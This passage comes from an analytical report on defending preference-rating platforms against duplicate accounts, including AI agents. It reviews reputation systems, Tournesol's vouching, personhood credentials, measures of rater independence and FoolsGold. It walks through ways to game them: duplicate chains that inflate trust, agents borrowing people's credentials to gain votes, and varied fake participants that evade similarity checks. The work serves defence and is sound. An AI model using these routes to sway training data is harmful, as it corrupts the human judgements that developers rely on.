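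Asymmetry alone is not enough, though. EigenTrust scores users by how often the walker visits them, so an attacker can raise a score by sending the walker in circles. According to Tran and colleagues, this can multiply a score by up to $1/a$, or ten if the walker jumps 10% of the time. The bound for the modified rule avoids this because it counts only a token's first arrival. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* (Hopcroft and Sheldon, 2008) introduced hitting-time scores, which also depend on when a walk first reaches an account. Liu, Parkes and Seuken found in *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils* that these scores resist manipulation better than PageRank, the web-ranking method that EigenTrust resembles. But attackers could still benefit significantly, so they proposed a more robust version that computes a separate score for each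 observer.

A more basic difficulty is that trust, unlike a vote, can be copied. Some systems measure trust by maximum flow, the most trust that can pass from an observer to an account through links of limited capacity. Suppose an agent has a score of 10 and vouches for three duplicates through links of capacity 10 each. The system calculates each score separately, so every duplicate also scores 10. No duplicate outranks the original, and by Cheng and Friedman's definitions the system is Sybil-proof. Yet the four accounts have a combined score of 40. As Tran and colleagues point out, duplicates with good reputations can together cast many false votes. Under the modified rule, 10 delegated votes remain 10, because each token ends at a single account.

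Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, showed how hard it is to prevent this kind of copying. They studied networks whose members do work for one another, such as sharing files, and use scores to decide whom to help. Their theorem covers scores that meet four conditions:

- Members with no history don't affect anyone else's score.
- From each observer's point of view, other members' names don't matter.
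- One favourable report can raise a newcomer's score.
- Nobody benefits from misreporting their own work.

They concluded that an attacker can use duplicates to obtain work without doing any in return under any such system. The second condition allows each observer to be a special starting point, so the theorem also applies to systems that Cheng and Friedman would call asymmetric.

Ten years later, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues found a mistake in the proof (*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, 2021). The proof didn't count the honest work the attacker had to do to become trusted. The attacker therefore has to work for the limited help that a single duplicate gets. They repaired the theorem by adding the condition that a new duplicate must not lower the scores of the existing ones. Under that condition, the attacker can do a fixed amount of honest work and collect unlimited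 rewards by adding duplicates. They report that Seuken and Parkes agreed with the correction.

Seuken and Parkes (2014), in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, had meanwhile published a version that does count the initial work. It assumes strong transitive trust, meaning that anyone who trusts a member also trusts any number of newcomers that member recommends. This assumption serves much the same purpose as the condition Stannat and colleagues added. If a member can pass trust on to only one newcomer, a system can prevent unlimited gains by letting trust run out. In the system Seuken and Parkes propose, helping a newcomer uses up some of the trust in whoever recommended them. An attacker can still gain a little, which Seuken and Parkes proved is unavoidable under their other conditions.

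Delegated votes run out in the same way, because the original gives up any vote it passes to a duplicate. Stannat and colleagues list a similar property among the conditions that together protect a system from unlimited gains. It requires that several duplicates attached to the same account score no more in total than one would alone. They note that this requirement can also give honest members lower scores than they deserve. The modified rule has a similar drawback, because a delegate who passes votes on to five good raters can give each only a fifth of those votes.

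SumUp applies these ideas to votes. Every vote has to travel along trust links to a trusted account called the collector, and most links can carry only one vote. If honest users have ten links to an attacker's accounts, about ten false votes get through, no matter how many duplicates are behind those links. On social networks from YouTube and Flickr, SumUp collected more than 90% of honest votes when fewer than 1% of honest users voted, and let through about one false vote per link to the attacker. The guarantee is only probabilistic, because an attacker who happens to be close to the collector can get many more votes through.

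Tran and colleagues also applied SumUp to voting records from the news site Digg. It flagged hundreds of articles that Digg had marked as popular. After checking a sample by hand, they believed that at least half of the flagged articles showed strong evidence of duplicate voting. They assume that trust links are hard to get because the links reflect relationships outside the network. An AI agent could get such links much more easily on a rating platform where people trust accounts for their judgements.

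### Vouching on Tournesol

Tournesol is a website where people compare YouTube videos and say which one they would recommend more widely. It fits a variant of the Bradley–Terry model to each user's comparisons and combines the resulting scores, with weights that depend on how much it trusts each user. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which has run the site since September 2023. The September 2024 version of the paper reports more than 10,000 active users and 190,000 comparisons.

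Users who confirm an e-mail address from a domain that is hard to join, such as the World Health Organization's, start with a trust of 1. Addresses from free providers don't count, because anyone can open many of them. Everyone else starts with 0 and relies on other users to vouch for them. The trust scores $t$ satisfy

$$t = \min\{p + 0.8\,V^{T}t,\; 1\},$$

where $p$ contains the starting values and $V$ the vouches. Each of a user's $n$ vouches has a strength of $1/(5+n)$. A single vouch from a fully trusted user is therefore worth $0.8/6$, or about 0.13, and five vouches are worth 0.08 each. If users had to split a fixed amount of trust, a second vouch would halve the value of the first, which would discourage people from vouching at all.

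Users keep all their own trust when they vouch for others, so vouching creates trust, whereas delegation only moves votes. Hoang and colleagues proved that the vouches of a single user with trust $t_u$ can add at most $4t_u$ to everyone's trust combined. An attacker can come close to this limit by having duplicates vouch for more duplicates. If a fully trusted attacker vouches for thousands of duplicates, the duplicates receive almost 0.8 in total. If these duplicates vouch for thousands more, the new ones receive almost 0.64 in total, and the sum $0.8 + 0.64 + \dots$ approaches 4. If a platform used such trust scores as starting weights in the modified rule, an agent could use duplicates to increase its combined starting weight from 1 to almost 5, even if honest users never vouched for a duplicate. Duplicates add nothing when every unverified account starts at 0.

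Tournesol's users wanted untrusted accounts to have some influence too. For each video, the system adds up the trust of everyone who has compared it to get a total $T$, and lets untrusted accounts share up to $2 + 0.1T$ votes. Suppose 30 fully trusted users have publicly compared a video, so untrusted accounts can share up to 5 votes. If six people with no trust also compare it, each gets about 0.83 votes. If one of the six then opens 44 duplicates, there are 50 such accounts with 0.1 votes each, and that person has 4.5 votes. Duplicates therefore still help on Tournesol, but all untrusted accounts together have at most 5 of the 35 votes on this video.

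If no trusted user has compared a video, untrusted accounts together have up to 2 votes, with no trusted votes to counter them. Tournesol limits the damage by pulling every combined score towards 0, so that one vote can move it by at most 0.1. Two votes can therefore move a score from 0 to at most 0.2, or about 20 points on the displayed scale from −100 to 100. Most preference datasets would need a similar safeguard, because only one person judges each pair.

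This is evidence that a platform can weight thousands of raters by trust with little computing power, since Tournesol runs on a small server with a four-core processor. It is weaker evidence that the system can resist a determined attack. In the simulations by Hoang and colleagues, pre-trusted users are always trustworthy and attackers vouch only for one another, so nobody tricks an honest user into vouching for a duplicate. The simulations also show a trade-off, because strict limits on each user's influence make the scores less accurate when most users are trustworthy. Tournesol doesn't let users delegate their votes, although Hoang and colleagues mention liquid democracy as a possible extension.

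### Who chooses the trusted raters

The modified rule treats genuine newcomers like duplicates. If the five new accounts in the ten-rater example belong to real people, B should win by 8 to 7, but A still wins by 7 to 3. The newcomers gain influence only if verified raters give up their own votes, which A's supporters have no reason to do.

Whoever verifies raters can also decide the result without any false accounts. If the platform verifies all three supporters of B but only two of A's seven supporters, B wins by 3 to 2. Delegation can't correct this, because A's other five supporters have no votes to pass on. Such a bias could be unintentional. Tournesol's rule about e-mail domains, for example, favours people who work for well-known institutions, and Hoang and colleagues added vouching because relying on such users alone would be "very exclusive". In preference training, the company training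 the model would probably choose the verified raters. It already decides which data to use, but the delegation rule could make its choice look like the result of a vote.

Kamvar and colleagues stress that pre-trusted users must not belong to a malicious group, and suggest that a network choose very few of them. A small set is easier to check, but each member has more power. If a platform verifies only ten of its 10,000 raters, an attacker who bribes two of those ten controls a fifth of the votes. With 1,000 verified raters, the attacker would have to bribe 200 to get the same share, but the platform would be more likely to verify some of the attacker's own accounts by mistake.

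As a compromise, a platform could follow Tournesol and give unverified accounts a small number of votes to share. If they share one vote for every ten verified raters, the five newcomers who prefer B have a fifth of a vote each, and A wins by 7 to 4. An agent with 5,000 duplicates would get at most one vote in total, but it would take almost all of that vote from the newcomers, who would be left with a thousandth of a vote between them.

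## Can duplicates be found before their ratings count?

A platform can find some duplicate accounts before it trains on their ratings, but neither of the two main methods finds all of them. The first method checks identity at registration, which can limit each person to one account but can't show whether that person or an AI system does the rating.

The second method compares the accounts' judgements and gives similar raters less weight. It can make exact copies almost useless. But honest raters often agree, and copies of one model can differ, so the method sometimes discounts honest raters and can miss copies.

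### Proving that a person has enrolled only once

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed *Personhood credentials*, digital credentials that let people show a website that they are real people and not AI systems, without disclosing personal information. A 2025 study of how to design such credentials, also titled *Personhood Credentials*, describes three parties: the user, the issuer and the service provider, which here would be the rating platform.

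The difficulty is to stop people from enrolling twice without keeping track of who they are. A common design works like this:

1. Ana visits an issuer, who checks that she is a person and has not enrolled before, for example by comparing a code derived from her iris with the codes of everyone already enrolled.
2. Ana's phone creates a secret number $s$, and the issuer adds a scrambled version of it to a list.
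3. To register with a platform named $p$, the phone computes a code $c = H(s, p)$. The function $H$ is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.
4. The phone sends $c$ with a zero-knowledge proof. This convinces the platform that $c$ comes from a secret on the issuer's list, without revealing which one.

If Ana tries to open a second account, her phone can only produce the same code again, so the platform refuses the account. Another website receives a different code because its name is different, so the two sites can't tell from the codes that they share a user.

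This only guarantees one account per credential. If the platform accepts credentials from three issuers who don't compare their records, Ana can open three accounts. She can also open an extra account if an issuer replaces a lost credential without cancelling the old one.

### Identity checks in 2026

World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, runs a system of this kind called World ID. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises. According to *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026), the system has no central database of individuals and encrypts identities so that the company can't read them, but it remains controversial. In October 2026, Zoom and several financial companies were adopting it to keep out malicious bots.

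Eightco (2026), an investor in World, said in July that Orbs had verified more than 18 million people. That is about 0.2% of the world's population, so a rating platform that required an Orb check would exclude almost everybody. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported in April that World had struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up.

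People can use World's app without visiting an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, but then it offers only a quick phone check or proof of attributes such as age or nationality. World reserves its proof that somebody is a unique person for those who have visited an Orb. A platform that accepted the phone check could confirm that somebody was present at each of six accounts, but not that they were six different people.

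An identity check can also make the data worse by keeping out genuine raters. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) compared three ways to screen 11,114 respondents to an online survey. Removing bogus respondents generally improved the data. But the one method that checked identity, by matching people to a national voter file, increased error because it removed valid respondents.

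### AI agents with a person behind them

No AI system can obtain its own personhood credential, but a platform that wants AI raters could require a verified person behind each one. World offers a toolkit for this called AgentKit. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* describes how verified people can use it to delegate their World ID to AI agents. Unchained lists Claude Code and Codex among the supported agents. Blockchain.News adds that services can set limits per person instead of per agent, for example by issuing one phone number that all of a person's agents share.

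A rating platform could do the same with votes. In the ten-rater example, if one person controls the AI agent's original account and its five duplicates, the six accounts share one vote and A still wins 7 to 3.

A credential shows who is behind an account but not who does the rating. If five other verified people each let the agent use their credential, the agent again has six votes and B wins by 8 to 7. Identity checks would not catch this, because the 15 accounts would still belong to 15 different people.

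The check still makes the attack harder, because the agent has to persuade or pay a person for each extra vote. That is probably a better deterrent than a CAPTCHA, and the costly-vote rules discussed earlier depend on such a cost. But the check does nothing when people voluntarily let an AI choose their ratings. If 1,000 verified raters privately ask the same AI model which answer is better, the platform receives one model's opinion 1,000 times, even though nobody has a second account.

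A platform could also let operators register AI agents that don't act for a particular person. Each operator would declare which accounts it runs, and those accounts would share a limit. This works for operators who are honest or can be held accountable. An operator who wants extra votes would register its other accounts as people, so the platform needs to check the identity of human accounts too.

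### How many raters already use AI

The best evidence comes from paid participants in online research. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Guntuku (2026) linked 712,930 submissions on one research platform to ChatGPT histories that the workers had donated. Of these workers, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 1% of submissions involved AI help. The rate had not detectably increased in more than three years, and 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

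These numbers may understate AI use in general, because they cover only ChatGPT and only people willing to share their histories. They also come from a platform known for high quality. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people in July and August 2025 and found signs of AI assistance in under 10% of responses on the recruitment site Prolific but in over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They tested only about 50 people at a time and could not confirm who had used AI, but the size of the gap suggests that the rate depends heavily on where a platform finds its raters.

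The difference matters for training. Suppose 70% of people prefer A, but a share $q$ of the ratings comes from an AI model that always prefers B. A then gets $0.7(1-q)$ of the ratings, which is less than half when $q$ exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. If $q$ is 1%, hardly anything changes. At 10%, A keeps its majority, but its fitted lead drops from 0.85 to 0.53. At 80%, A gets only 14% of the ratings.

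Platforms are poorly prepared to detect AI-assisted submissions. Half of those that Guntuku found involved bounded responses, a category that includes choosing between two answers. The research platform's AI detector did not cover these because it was built for open-ended responses. Workers were almost always paid for assisted submissions, even when the instructions prohibited AI.

Xu and Malkin note that language models can pass the usual attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular option. Asking people not to use AI may help a little, since they detected no AI use among the 50 people they asked on Prolific. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of the data. The AI agents they tested, which operate a web browser, often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer surveys meant for people, so a platform may find some undeclared agents by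 asking.

### How many independent raters there really are

Raters who make the same mistakes add less information than their number suggests, whether or not they are duplicates. To measure how much less, suppose that $n$ raters each judge with variance $\sigma^2$ and that the average correlation between two raters is $r$. The variance of their average judgement is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr).$$

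For $m$ independent raters it would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number of independent raters,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

If $r$ is 0, all $n$ raters count, and if $r$ is 1, they count as one. With 100 raters and a correlation $r$ of 0.5, the effective number of raters is 100/50.5, or about 2. Adding more raters barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$, which is 2 here.

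| Average correlation | 10 raters | 100 raters | 1,000 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

AI judges are near the bottom of this table. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies classify how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent judges. When the models chose the better of two answers, as raters do, they counted as 2.0.

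This makes unanimous AI verdicts much less reliable than they look. When all nine models agreed on a sentence pair, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The full panel was never clearly better than its best member. Weighting the models by accuracy hardly helped, because no weighting can recover information that none of the models has.

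The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may be less alike. But correlated errors also appear beyond this panel. Kohli reports that Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated errors in large language models* (2025) and found that on some benchmarks, models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time. People make correlated mistakes too, though fewer. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators count as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones.

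A platform could use the formula to discount a group of similar accounts. The agent's six accounts would count as one vote if they always made the same errors, and as 1.7 votes if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. In both cases A beats B if everyone else keeps a full vote.

To do this, the platform has to measure the correlation between raters' errors, not how often they agree. Suppose 100 raters each recognise the better answer 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They usually agree because they are usually right. If the better answer is equally likely to appear first or second, the correlation between two raters' choices is $(2 \times 0.9 - 1)^2 = 0.64$. Putting this into the formula would reduce these 100 accurate raters to 1.6 votes, while 100 people who tossed coins would keep all 100 votes.

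Kohli avoided this problem by using questions with known answers, which a platform that collects preferences usually doesn't have.

### Sharing weight among similar raters

Another approach needs no correct answers, only a measure of how far apart two raters are. In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025), Berriaud and Wattenhofer develop rules under which similar items share their weight. They designed the rules mainly for benchmarks, so that adding ten nearly identical tests doesn't count the same skill ten times. A rule that recognises only exact copies would treat a slightly altered copy as new, so their rules change weights gradually as items become more alike.

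Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, extend this to any measure of distance, with social media posts as their main example. Their simplest method connects any two items closer together than some threshold. It groups items with identical connections, gives every group the same weight, and divides that weight equally within the group. It then averages the results over all thresholds up to a chosen maximum.

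Suppose a platform applies this to raters. It gives every new account the same test comparisons and defines the distance between two accounts as the share on which they disagree. Ben and an AI agent are far apart, so each has half the weight. The agent then opens 100 more accounts, any two of which disagree on 5% of the test. The platform averages over thresholds from 0 to 20%.

For thresholds below 5%, which make up a quarter of the range, all 102 accounts look separate and Ben gets only 1/102. For the rest, the agent's accounts form one group and Ben gets ½. His average is

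$$\tfrac14 \times \tfrac1{102} + \tfrac34 \times \tfrac12 \approx 0.38.$$

The agent has about 62% of the weight, compared with 99% if every account counted equally. Even with a million such accounts, Ben would keep at least 37.5%. Berriaud and colleagues show more generally that the limit on the gain from near-copies depends on how far apart they are, not on how many there are. This also helps the platform, which doesn't have to accuse anyone of running a fake account.

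The limit does not apply to dissimilar accounts. The distances must also be reliable, which is difficult with few ratings. This example needs a shared test because two raters in a dataset such as PRISM have no comparisons in common. Short tests also produce false alarms. If 100 unrelated raters take a 40-comparison test and any two have a ½ probability of agreeing on each comparison, about five of the 4,950 pairs will agree on at least 30 by chance.

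A deeper problem is that the method can treat honest agreement as duplication. Suppose the seven supporters of A gave identical answers on the test, while the three supporters of B gave answers far from everyone else's and from one another's. The method counts A's supporters as one group and B's as three, so B wins by 3 to 1 even though A has more supporters.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the ratings are for. If they are meant to establish which of two medical answers is correct, and all seven people learned from the same outdated textbook, their agreement is weak evidence and there is a good case for discounting it. If the ratings are meant to show which answer people would rather receive, each of the seven is entitled to a vote, regardless of why they agree. Berriaud and Wattenhofer make a similar distinction, noting that equal treatment is essential for voters but not for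 the tests in a benchmark.

### Evidence from hospital data

Researchers have tested both identity checks and similarity weighting in federated learning, which lets several hospitals, for example, train one model without sharing patients' records. Each hospital trains the model on its own data and sends the changes to a central computer, which combines them. Someone who registers fake hospitals can distort the model, much as duplicate raters can distort combined ratings.

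One defence, FoolsGold, compares all the changes each participant has sent so far with everyone else's. The closer a participant's best match, the less weight that participant gets. Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023) explain in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* that honest participants can also resemble one another, so FoolsGold includes a correction meant to spare them. They also note that the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of participants. With 10,000 raters, a platform would have to compare about 50 million pairs.

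In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) divided 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals and trained a model to predict which patients would die in hospital. The model's score was the probability that it assigned a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With FoolsGold and no attack, the model scored 0.889.

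When the false participants all behaved identically, FoolsGold gave them no weight and the score stayed at 0.888, even when they made up 60% of all participants. When they varied their behaviour, just five of them among the ten hospitals were enough to lower the score to 0.464. The real hospitals were learning from similar patients, so they now resembled one another more than the false participants did, and FoolsGold reduced the real hospitals' weights instead. By the 26th round of training, the false participants had all the weight.

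The identity check admitted only hospitals with a credential from a trusted authority. It rejected every false participant, however they behaved, and the score stayed at its normal level of about 0.87. But it had no effect on credentialed hospitals that behaved dishonestly. When the two largest hospitals trained on reversed outcomes, the average score fell to 0.411. Combining the identity check with a median instead of an average raised it to 0.893. A median alone had failed once half the participants were false, but the identity check kept dishonest participants in the minority.

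This suggests that a rating platform should combine an identity check with a method that tolerates some dishonest raters, such as the medians that Kleine Buening and colleagues use. But similarity is harder to judge from ratings than from the hospitals' data, because each hospital sent 4,225 numbers per round, while a rater in PRISM makes about 41 choices in total. The identity check also relied on an authority that licenses hospitals and that the researchers assumed to be honest, whereas AI agents usually have no such licence.

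### What counts as one AI rater

An identity check also requires a decision about whose identity to check. Suppose a developer offers four fine-tuned versions of a model, 1,000 people use them as personal assistants, and 1,200 running instances register as raters. Together, the raters would have 1,200 votes if each instance gets a vote, 4 if each model version does, 1 if each developer does, or 1,000 if each person served by an assistant does.

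Giving votes to instances brings back the problem of duplicates. But some instances differ in ways that matter. If one is instructed to judge medical answers as a doctor would and another as a patient would, they may disagree for good reasons, and a platform that merged them would lose information.

If votes belong to models, the platform has to decide how much fine-tuning makes a new model, and a developer can produce new versions cheaply. Separate models may not be independent either. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation between models from different companies was 0.39, only slightly below the 0.44 for models from the same company. Rewording the prompt for all nine judges left their effective number at about 2.2. Kohli did not compare different prompts within one model, so it is unclear how independent prompts alone can make two instances of the same model.

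Giving each developer one vote would make duplication harder, because developers are harder to multiply than models and a platform can check a company's registration. But a developer may have a commercial interest in which answers win. A developer that has published a model's weights also can't control who runs it, so it could hardly take responsibility for every rater built on that model. The rule would give an assistant with a million users the same influence as one with ten users.

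For questions about what people want, the people a platform serves have the best claim to the votes. The platform could use the modified Random Walk Rule and give starting votes only to verified people. A person could then let one assistant or twenty cast their vote, and the platform would not have to decide whether the twenty were the same rater. For factual questions, the number of people behind a model matters less, because having a thousand users doesn't make its answer more likely to be correct. For these questions, the platform could treat all instances of a model as one source unless tests with known answers showed that their errors were independent.

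Giving people the votes works only if their assistants judge as they would. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, found that "digital twins", AI stand-ins for survey respondents, estimated public opinion poorly and made especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The twins also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). An assistant with detailed information about its user might do better. A platform could test this by asking a random sample of users to judge some comparisons themselves and checking how often their assistants had made the same choice.
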